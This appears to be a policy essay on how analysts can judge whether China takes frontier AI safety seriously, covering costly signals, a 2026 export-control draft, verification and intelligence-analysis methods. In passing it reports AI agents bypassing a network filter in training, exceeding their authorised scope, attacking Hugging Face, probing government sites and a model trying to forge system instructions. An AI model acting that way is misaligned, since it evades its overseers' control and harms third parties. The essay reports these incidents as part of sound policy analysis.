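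So a foreign official who meets the association may be talking to sincere people in an organisation that cannot make a developer do anything. The official would learn more by asking about its members. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all evaluate models, and some of their tests have checked whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works for the industry ministry and coordinates bodies such as the national semiconductor association. Its membership surprised the researchers because it has little connection to AI safety. They thought it might be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

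The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted in his July keynote, has 29 members, a measure of China's diplomatic reach. The training places Xi offered in the same speech will cost money, but a government that only wanted friends in developing countries would pay for them too. The organisation would be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk if it could demand test results from a Chinese developer and had the engineers to check them. It does not appear to have the power to demand them. Its role is also uncertain because Beijing still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

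### Scientists who speak for themselves

Academics and former officials from both countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call track II dialogues. R. David Edelman, an American participant in a dialogue on AI and national security, had been involved for seven years when he discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The dialogue therefore began before the American chip controls of 2022, and those controls can't explain why the Chinese side joined.

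Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Several prominent ones signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

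These statements are fairly good evidence of what the signatories believe, especially if they repeat them in Chinese to colleagues who want faster development. They are much weaker evidence about the state. For example, Wen Gao's move from his 2021 warning to putting development first shows that one scientist's emphasis changed, not that Chinese policy did.

The scientists can also influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main route by which ideas reach the party's leaders, and Xue Lan, one of the association's leading figures, advises the State Council. His private view of AI risk may therefore matter more than a junior diplomat's official one. But professors who worry about catastrophe travel to conferences, while DeepSeek's engineers probably can't because they don't have their passports. Foreigners who hear only from the professors will probably overestimate how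 worried Chinese developers are.

### Why hold talks that prove so little?

Some former American officials think the talks are worth having even if China's attendance shows nothing about its intentions. At an event Chow covered, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility" into China's AI, including its failures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. But he thought September's modest results might be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

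On this view, the Geneva talks were useful because they went badly. American negotiators already knew that Xi had agreed to the idea of talks. In Geneva they learned what his officials would say when someone raised runaway AI and which subject those officials preferred, neither of which they could have learned from the Bletchley Declaration.

Chu also wanted to stay close enough to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials expect their American counterparts to think this way, they have a good reason to send people who know little about China's best models. A delegation without engineers could therefore be a security precaution, and it doesn't prove that nobody in Beijing cares about the subject.

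Some details of a meeting are still harder to stage than a delegation's attendance. The comparisons below are inferences from the record so far.

| Detail | Weak evidence of seriousness | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes | Diplomats and trade negotiators | Engineers who have run the tests under discussion |
| What they ask for | Relief from chip controls | Help with a danger they have found in their own models |
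| What they offer | A principle, such as human control | A reporting threshold, a deadline and a named office |
| What they write down | Two accounts that differ | The same commitment in both governments' texts |
| What they refuse | Everything, as a matter of principle | One specific request, with a reason that outsiders can check |
| What they do next | Schedule another meeting | Give Chinese companies an instruction that matches what they told foreigners |

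An instruction to companies would be the most persuasive of these, because its audience is domestic. For example, Chinese delegates might accept that an AI agent's escape from a test counts as an incident. If the internet regulator then ordered developers to report every such escape within a day, the companies would have to set up monitoring and train staff, and some would probably complain. Even if the reports stayed secret, foreigners could read the order.

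## Which indicators would be costly to fake?

An act can hurt a government or company and still be weak evidence that it takes safety seriously, because the actor may get something else in return. The separation condition depends on how much the act would hurt serious actors compared with unserious ones, and a side benefit reduces that harm for both.

Let c be what an act costs a government that isn't serious about safety, b what the government gains from the act for reasons unrelated to safety, and v the value of being believed. The government will act whenever c − b < v. Suppose c is 10 and v is 3. With no side benefit, the government would lose 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. If the act also protects an industry, a benefit worth 8, the net cost falls to 2 and the government acts. An analyst who overlooks that benefit will think the government made a sacrifice when it came out ahead.

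The table applies this to seven acts that might show seriousness about frontier safety. The middle columns are inferences. The last column covers only public information, so it would omit a model that a regulator stopped privately.

| Indicator | Cost to an unserious actor | Cheapest way to fake it | Main rival explanation | Seen in China by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a leading model after a failed safety test | Sales, and perhaps its lead | Blame safety for a delay that has another cause | Technical faults, scarce chips or legal trouble | No known case |
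| Punishing a major company for a frontier safety breach | Investment, and damage to a national champion | Fine a minor firm | Politics, or an offence involving data or content | For data, but no known case for frontier safety |
| An evaluator with legal power to block release | Control over launch dates | Grant the power and never use it | Control of political content | For content only |
| Years of computing power and senior staff for safety | Chips and engineers that could build products | Relabel ordinary quality control as safety | The research also improves products | Some growth in testing, with no public figures |
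| Prompt disclosure of its own AI incidents | Customers, and secrets about what its models can do | Publish only harmless incidents | Somebody else was about to reveal it | Some laboratory findings, but no known prompt report of a serious incident |
| Restricting the release of dangerous model weights | Foreign users and influence | Restrict models that nobody planned to release | Protection of industry, or leverage over rivals | Proposed in October 2026 |
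| Admitting outside verification of training and computing | Commercial and military secrets | Show inspectors one well-prepared site | Washington offered something valuable in exchange | Some interest, but no known inspection |

### Withholding a finished model

A company that holds back a leading model loses sales and may permanently lose some customers to competitors. But if the model is late anyway, the company can improve its reputation by blaming a safety test. Chinese developers have an extra reason for delays because their engineers lose time adapting models to domestic chips, according to Graylin and colleagues. People in the industry described these chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

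OpenAI's actions in September 2026 are a useful comparison. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

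The timing made the pause expensive for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, so customers who wanted something newer could switch to a competitor. The pause also interrupted work on whatever OpenAI planned to sell next. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time, and companies raising money usually prefer to show investors a new product.

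A sceptic could answer that OpenAI gave up less than it seems. It had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 was meant to improve on, at the start of the month, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer version would have earned. It was also already in trouble, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, a senator had opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining several AI companies. If OpenAI had released a model that had overstepped its limits in internal tests, anyone harmed by it would have had a strong case in court. The Associated Press linked the training pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, which suggests OpenAI may have been worried about the government's reaction as well as the model.

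The decision still means something if the sceptic's legal explanation is right, because courts and regulators are supposed to make companies hold back dangerous products. But a company that stopped for fear of investigators might restart once they lost interest, whether or not it had fixed the problem. The other common suspicion, that American companies talk about safety to protect their market position, fits this case badly, because a company doesn't protect its position by shelving its newest model a week after a competitor's launch.

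The Chinese equivalent would be a developer such as Moonshot postponing a finished flagship model, publishing the test the model failed, and later releasing a repaired version. If the repaired model were open-weight, foreign laboratories could check whether the fault was fixed. The nearest known event is ByteDance and Alibaba's withdrawal of AI companions, which followed new rules rather than a failed test for catastrophic risk.

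### Punishment and the power to block

Chinese regulators have shown that they will hurt a large technology company. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. It had opened the investigation two days after Didi listed in New York, and many observers thought Didi's real offence was listing abroad without Beijing's approval.

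A fine on an AI developer would raise the same doubt. It would be evidence about frontier safety only if the authorities said what the company had done, such as skipping a biological test or concealing a failed one. The company's political standing would also matter. If DeepSeek received a heavy fine while officials were still praising it as a national champion, safety would be a more likely reason than if it had already fallen out of favour.

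An evaluator that can block a release would act earlier than punishment, which comes only after a breach or the resulting harm. China's internet regulator has the power to block releases but is not publicly known to have used it because of a catastrophic risk. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests are more relevant to frontier safety, appear to lack that power.

If China did create such an evaluator, the easiest deception would be to have it approve everything. If about 5 per cent of models deserve to fail, an honest evaluator that examined 40 would have only a 13 per cent chance of finding nothing to block (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Forty approvals in a row would therefore be suspicious but not conclusive, because developers who expect a strict examination fix their models before submitting them. An analyst could look for signs of those fixes, such as postponed launches or complaints from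 companies about the examiners. If companies never complained, the evaluator probably wouldn't be constraining them much.

### Chips and people

Spending is a poor measure of safety work because companies decide what to count. A developer can relabel its existing spending on crash prevention and customer complaints as "safety." Computing power and senior engineers are better indicators because they are harder to spare, particularly in China, where diverting a tenth of a laboratory's chips may delay its next model.

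Promising computing power costs a developer much less than providing it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and the company dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received its share. Anyone who took the announcement as evidence of seriousness would have had to reverse that judgement within a year, which is why the indicator in the table specifies years.

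Outsiders can seldom see how a developer divides its chips, but they can learn something about how it uses its staff from the author lists on its research papers. If its best-known engineers publish on dangerous capabilities for three years running, the developer has probably given up some of their time on products. It has given up much less if only interns and university partners sign the papers. The subject also matters, because papers on making agents follow instructions may just reflect what customers want, while customer demand is less likely to explain papers on pathogens.

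ByteDance's expansion of safety testing is the closest recent example from China. An analyst would want to know how many people and chips it involved, and whether they were still assigned to safety testing in 2028.

### Disclosing its own incidents

A company that reports its own AI incident tells customers that its product is unreliable and tells foreign governments what its models can do. In China, the report may also embarrass local officials. A company that doesn't take safety seriously would rather say nothing if the incident is likely to stay hidden.

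How informative a disclosure is depends on how likely it was that someone else would have exposed the incident. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company 10 in lost business, while being exposed by someone else would cost it 15. If the chance of exposure is 90 per cent, silence has an expected cost of 13.5, so even a company that cares nothing about safety will disclose. If the chance is 20 per cent, silence has an expected cost of only 3, and a company that discloses anyway gives up 7 on average. An analyst should therefore ask who else knew. If an escaped agent reached another company's servers, the developer may have disclosed the incident only because it expected to be exposed. The disclosure was voluntary if the agent never left the developer's own systems.

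By that standard, DeepSeek deserves some credit for its reports on its own agents, since outsiders were unlikely to find out otherwise. But those reports were technical accounts for engineers, not timely warnings, and the damage stayed inside the company. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could produce stronger evidence if a Chinese official used it to report a serious accident that American agencies had not noticed. The public might never hear of such a report, so the best evidence of this kind may be available only to governments.

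### A worked case: the export-control draft of October 2026

If Beijing stopped developers from publishing dangerous weights, it would lose foreign users and influence, both of which it values. But developers also keep weights private for profit. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that Alibaba kept certain models more closed for business reasons.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require licences.

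One ban covers AI that writes malicious code, disguises it from defenders and is powerful enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Others cover models trained on "core data" (the state's most sensitive category) and advanced agents built for sensitive government or military uses. The licence requirement covers the weights, source code and architecture of models that reach 10²⁶ training operations or two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten.

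The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI entries. In answers to journalists reproduced by ITHome, a spokesperson warned that malicious-code tools could threaten national security and humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them. The spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI always under human control.

#### Which models the thresholds would catch

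ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese officials seem to have borrowed the 10²⁶ figure, since California's SB 53 and a 2023 American executive order use the same one.

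The parameter threshold has more immediate effects because four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, had already passed two trillion parameters. Many Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task. Counting training operations therefore understates these models' capability. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has and could keep it just under two trillion.

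The top-ten rule is the most revealing. It doesn't name a ranking body, and a model could qualify on any of several measures, including overall performance, worldwide use, training efficiency and *anquan*, which again may mean safety or security. A model could therefore need an export licence because it was one of the safest in the world. This makes sense if the ministries want to protect valuable technology, but not if they want to keep dangerous models from spreading.

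#### One model, four ways abroad

Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with three trillion parameters that falls under the licence requirement but none of the bans. Moonshot would need no licence to let a foreign bank use the model through an online app or API. It would need one to give the bank the weights to run on the bank's own computers. It would also need one to run the model on its own cloud servers abroad, but could get that licence automatically. It could also get an automatic licence to publish the weights, and the model would then be in the public domain and outside the controls.

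Under the draft, publishing a model's weights would be easier than giving them to a single bank, even though publishing gives up all control over the model. A rule designed around catastrophic misuse would probably make publishing harder than the private transfer. The draft's approach suits a government that wants Chinese open models to spread while it monitors private transfers of technology.

The proposal may have encouraged developers to release models sooner. ChinaTalk points out that they had a reason to publish large models before the rules became final, since the rules would not apply to technology that was already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, a service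 that gives developers access to many models. There is no evidence that DeepSeek timed the release to avoid the rules.

#### What else Beijing gets

The catalogue's history has little to do with AI safety. According to ChinaTalk, in recent years it has mostly listed technologies whose production China dominates, such as rare-earth processing, magnets and battery materials. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale.

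The new draft would give Chinese authorities a say in other deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved to Singapore.

Commentators sympathetic to Beijing defended the draft on similar grounds. A commentary in Hong Kong's HK01 described the listed technologies as national assets and bargaining chips against American semiconductor controls. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* presented the revision as protecting China's economic and technological interests. It blamed American investment rules for a Chinese AI video company closing its Shenzhen business and moving its whole team to the United States.

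ChinaTalk sorts most of the AI entries into two categories, those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. The first includes large models, chip design and computing clusters. The second includes training data, cyberattack tools and translation software for China's minority languages, which has no obvious connection with losing control of AI. The solar entries show the commercial motive more clearly. The ministry justified them by citing solar technology's use in defence and aerospace, so it does not invoke security only for AI.

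Two entries do fit the ministry's safety argument. The ban on malicious-code tools would keep a dangerous capability from foreign criminals and would bring Chinese industry little direct benefit. The biomedical list would also ban the export of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities through genetic modification or repeated passage. But a government can refuse to export an AI cyberweapon for the same reason it refuses to export a missile, and still build and use both at home. The draft controls only exports, so it would not stop a Chinese developer from training a model that can copy itself, or a Chinese agency from running it.

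In an example with invented numbers, a government that feared catastrophic AI would propose the licence rules for large models with probability 0.8, and one that wanted only to protect industry would do so with probability 0.75. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, which would raise an analyst's probability that Beijing is serious from 0.4 to 0.42. For the malicious-code ban, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the same 0.4 to 0.5. The large-model rules are weaker evidence than the ban, even though they would cost Chinese companies far more, because Beijing benefits from them in so many other ways.

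#### After the comments closed

The public could comment until 15 November. According to ITHome, comments went to the commerce ministry's bureau of security and control, an office concerned with trade. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue. Korean law firm Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the final scope as undecided on 1 December. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called the changes a proposal. Both articles may have been written some weeks before they appeared, so they don't rule out a decision that the lawyers hadn't yet noticed.

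One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

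Colville also thinks the immediate aim is to monitor exports rather than obstruct them. But nobody knows how automatic the licensing would be. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take about ten working days, and China has no established procedure for technology. Officials who can issue a licence slowly can delay or stop a release without writing a new rule. They could use this power to keep a dangerous model from the public, but also to punish a company or put pressure on Washington.

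The trade dispute may help show which use they have in mind. On 17 November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). A week later it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Global Times, *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*, 2026). Beijing tightens and loosens such controls as relations change. If it drops the AI entries in return for chips, the leverage explanation will look stronger. If it relaxes the controls on large models and chip design but keeps the malicious-code ban, that would suggest the ban has a purpose other than leverage.

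An even better test would be whether Chinese regulators ban developers from publishing any model that could run a serious cyberattack, with no exception for open source. Such a ban would restrict the releases that Beijing's own AI strategy depends on, and it would give Beijing little leverage over foreigners.

### Letting outsiders check

For the other six indicators, foreigners depend largely on what Chinese organisations choose to make public. Outside verification would let them examine training and computing directly. It could also show whether a developer ran the pre-release safety tests it described.

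*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this might work. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI development and use involving thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the chips, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built much of the equipment or tested it against a determined cheat.

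Several layers help because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Suppose each of the six has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a secret training run. If they work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 per cent. If the host government could disable the three that rely on people, perhaps by threatening every employee who might talk, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, which is still far better than one layer alone. The layers that rely on people are still worth keeping because a chip can record that a computation took place but not what it was for.

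The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements they would otherwise like because the monitoring needed to detect violations would also reveal military weaknesses. CSET describes a similar tension between transparency and security in its work on AI signals, and suggests that governments consider how to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

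The problem is acute for Chinese laboratories because, Graylin found, they still train their leading models mostly on advanced Nvidia chips, which they reach through partners abroad. An inspector who traced a model's training would learn where those chips were and who had supplied them, which would help Washington enforce its November rules against renting them. A laboratory that is serious about safety could therefore still refuse American inspections to protect its access to chips.

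China's acceptance of inspectors would be much more informative than its refusal, because nearly all governments would refuse. Suppose a government that is serious about AI safety would admit inspectors with probability 0.1, and an unserious one with probability 0.005. An analyst who began with a 0.4 probability that China is serious would raise it to about 0.93 if China admitted them, but lower it only to about 0.38 if China refused. Washington could make acceptance less informative by offering too much in exchange. If it promised to lift its chip controls in return for access, an unserious government might accept and try to manage what the inspectors saw.

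Narrower arrangements would put fewer secrets at risk. Several people at the Shanghai conference volunteered to Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Participants in one session discussed common tests and shared incident classifications, and cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and neither their support nor the session's discussion amounted to an offer to open a data centre.

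If Beijing did offer inspections, it could most easily fake openness by inviting inspectors to a single well-run site. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing the sites themselves and comparing the number of chips they found with an independent estimate of the total. If a company appeared to control 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors could account for only 60,000, the other 40,000 could be training an undeclared model. Some of those chips would probably be in other countries, so inspectors would need permission from those governments too.

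## How can an analyst look for deception without assuming it?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States invaded five months later. Investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones.

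The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of the 2005 Robb-Silberman report, traces this mistake partly to an earlier one. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had hidden a large programme and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. Analysts then reasonably assumed that Iraq might be hiding weapons again. Over the next decade this hypothesis became a presumption, until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons and treating contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

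For example, most agencies thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which turned out to be the best explanation. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Yet analysts called Iraq's explanation a "cover story", and the commission concluded that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

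Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a country has a weapons programme, and that a thorough search would detect a real programme half the time. If one search finds nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 67 per cent, and after three independent searches that find nothing, to about 33 per cent. An analyst who attributes every empty search to good concealment remains 80 per cent sure.

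The WMD Commission blamed the intelligence agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had about Iraq's weapons. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories came from one fabricator, codenamed Curveball, whose stories matched what CIA analysts already thought. The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons, so even an excellent spy might not have settled the matter.

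An analyst who has decided that China stages its AI safety work could read any evidence as confirmation. If DeepSeek publishes an embarrassing test result, it must be trying to gain credibility, and if it publishes nothing, it must be hiding something. An analyst convinced that China is sincere can make the same mistake by taking a good result as proof of care and a bad one as proof of honesty.

### Feeding what people already expect

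Two decades before the Iraq war, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described this problem in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), using psychological experiments to explain why deception so often succeeds. People fit new facts into beliefs they already hold, so a deceiver can strengthen a belief far more easily than change it. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, to make its other double agents look more reliable. The Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

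First impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In one experiment, people tried to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters admitted this, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Likewise, a reader who first learned of China's planned AI law from the South Korean report about loss of control might keep that impression after reading Caixin's account, which doesn't mention loss of control.

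Some Western AI safety specialists expect Chinese views to converge with their own. They meet Chinese scientists who share their worries, and they find familiar phrases such as "red lines" in Chinese frameworks. A deceiver could easily exploit this expectation by supplying more of the same phrases. Other Westerners, particularly those who deal with China mainly as a rival, expect it to be pretending. They can explain away a real sacrifice without anyone deceiving them. But their scepticism would also help a Chinese developer that wanted to hide its safety tests and the dangerous abilities those tests had revealed.

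Heuer thought that several biases lead analysts to see deception where there is none. Deception is a satisfying explanation because it attributes events to a plan rather than to blunders and quarrels between agencies. Successful deceptions are also easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody deceived anyone. And people tend to attribute others' behaviour to character but their own to circumstances. Heuer noticed that American specialists on the Soviet Union attributed Chinese behaviour to the nature of the Chinese, but saw Soviet leaders as constrained by their situation. China specialists did the reverse. Someone who knows American AI companies well might similarly blame OpenAI's unpublished tests on lawyers and Moonshot's on dishonesty.

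### A checklist for suspicion

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a handbook of techniques for judging adversaries who may be hiding their intentions or capabilities. The agency's deception checklist has four parts: motive, opportunity and means; past practice; how easily sources can be manipulated; and the evaluation of evidence. Applying it to China's AI safety posture requires some inference.

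Chinese developers have a motive to deceive, since they want relief from chip controls and more foreign customers. But sincere developers want these things too, so motive is weak evidence of deception. Beijing also has opportunities to mislead, because it hosts conferences, issues its own English translations and can read how American think tanks interpret them. It has much less opportunity with open-weight models that foreign laboratories have already downloaded.

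Means are the weakest part of the case for nationwide deception, because Godson and Wirtz say it requires coordination between agencies. If anyone was trying to make all Chinese organizations give the same account, they failed to stop CAICT from rating two Chinese coding models as high risk, or DeepSeek from admitting that its model had tried to forge system instructions.

The relevant past practice includes the accusations that China broke its 2015 hacking pledge and the fake accounts that posted about data centres. It also includes occasions when officials passed up a useful lie, as when Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown instead of pretending to agree. Leaving out these occasions makes deception look more common than it is. If a government had misled foreigners in five of fifty comparable promises, the true rate would be 10 per cent, but an analyst who remembered only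 those five and five honest ones would estimate 50 per cent.

To judge how easily someone could manipulate a source, an analyst needs to know who controls it and whether they know Washington relies on it. A conversation with the host of a conference is easy to manipulate. A laboratory's technical papers are harder to manipulate, because engineers elsewhere use them and may notice errors. A downloaded model's answers to a foreign tester's private questions are harder still.

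The last part of the checklist covers whether each piece of evidence is accurate and whether anything independent confirms it. Heuer found that people tend to classify a source as reliable or unreliable and then forget their doubts. Those doubts matter because if an argument needs three independent facts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent. Repetition can also be mistaken for confirmation. The WMD Commission found that daily reports to the president had seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. The anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities would be no better supported if ten more articles repeated it from the same person.

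### Making the explanations compete

The checklist can show that deception is possible, but not whether it explains the evidence better than the alternatives. Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), to make that comparison.

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the method into eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
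2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including things that ought to be visible but aren't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one fact at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
4. Remove facts that fit everything, and reword or merge explanations that the evidence cannot separate.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove that explanation.
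6. Find the few facts on which the conclusion depends, and consider whether they could be wrong or whether a deceiver could have planted them.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

A fact that fits every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them, just as a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. In the first step, the analyst treats deception differently from other hypotheses because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. Deception should stay on the list until something disproves it or a systematic search has found nothing. The Iraq analysts kept deception on their list but never settled what kind of search would justify removing it.

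The table below applies the third step to the five explanations of China's overall frontier safety posture. The ratings are inferences, and another analyst could reasonably change some of them.

| Fact | Serious | Divided | Reputational | Staged | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control in July 2026 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The internet regulator makes companies test chatbots for political content | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
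| No major developer has released a frontier text model with public tests for cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks | Against | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Kimi K3 helped government testers with cyberattacks without objecting | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |
| CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025 | Against | Fits | Fits | Strongly against | Fits |
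| Beijing rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown | Slightly against | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |

Xi's speech and the filing regime fit all the explanations equally well, so the analyst drops them in the fourth step. CAICT's ranking best distinguishes the explanations, because a state faking concern about runaway AI would be unlikely to let a ministry's own academy play down that risk. The missing tests also count against staging, because a state staging safety work would need something to show. Kimi K3's behaviour counts against the explanation that safety work is hidden, because if Moonshot had been doing thorough safety work in private, the released model would probably have refused more requests.

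Nationwide staging fits the facts in this table poorly, but nothing in the table counts against a narrower explanation, that one outward-facing association stages its activities. The association could do that whatever Moonshot released or the foreign ministry announced. The divided and reputational explanations both fit every fact, so the evidence does not distinguish between them. They may describe different organisations, with the divided explanation fitting the research institutes and the reputational one fitting the companies. Knowing who asked for the proposed export ban on malicious-code tools, and which companies opposed it, would help to separate the two explanations.

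The sixth step reveals a timing problem. CAICT published its ranking eight months before Xi's speech, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the same month as the speech. If Chinese leaders became serious about frontier safety in the middle of 2026, neither the ranking nor the launch would reflect the change. The case against the explanation that they are serious would then rest on missing test results and the rejection of one American's proposal.

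### Does the method work?

Intelligence agencies adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses because it seemed sensible, although no one had shown that it worked. After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured techniques like this one.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. They trained a random half in the method and told them to use it, while the others worked however they liked. Every analyst estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as the detainee's age and languages. The trained group was better at judging which clues were useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

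Dhami and colleagues (2019) then examined how the same analysts had worked. Eighty per cent of the untrained group had drawn up a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained group had ignored the advice to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment is therefore a better test of the training than of the table. Because it included no deception and all the clues were accurate, it also cannot show whether the method helps people notice a planted clue.

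*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* had a related difficulty.

In a 2020 experiment, 191 law students investigated a criminal suspect. Both the trained and untrained groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so the method had no bias to correct. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the table.

Mandel and colleagues also object to ranking explanations only by the evidence against them. An explanation with four facts strongly in its favour and one strongly against it would rank below an explanation with almost nothing in its favour and one fact mildly against it. The China table has this weakness. The divided and reputational explanations rank highest partly because they are too vague to conflict with much of the evidence.

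Replacing the words in the table with probabilities reduces the problem, because an explanation then gains more support from a fact it strongly predicted. An analyst might put the probability that CAICT would publish its ranking at 0.5 if the divided explanation were true and 0.1 if the state were staging its concern, a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the divided explanation. For Xi's speech the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.9, a ratio of about 0.9, which is so close to 1 that the speech hardly helps to distinguish the two explanations.

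The experiment also suggested an easier way to improve accuracy. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the basic rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 per cent, and then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. A team studying China could do the same if its members filled in the table separately before discussing it. But averaging would not remove an error they all shared, such as relying on the same bad translation.

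### Deciding in advance what would count

Heuer advised analysts to work out what signs a hidden plan would produce, how likely they would be to see those signs, and what to conclude if they didn't. This is best done before looking, because an analyst who has already found nothing can easily conclude that there was no hidden plan.

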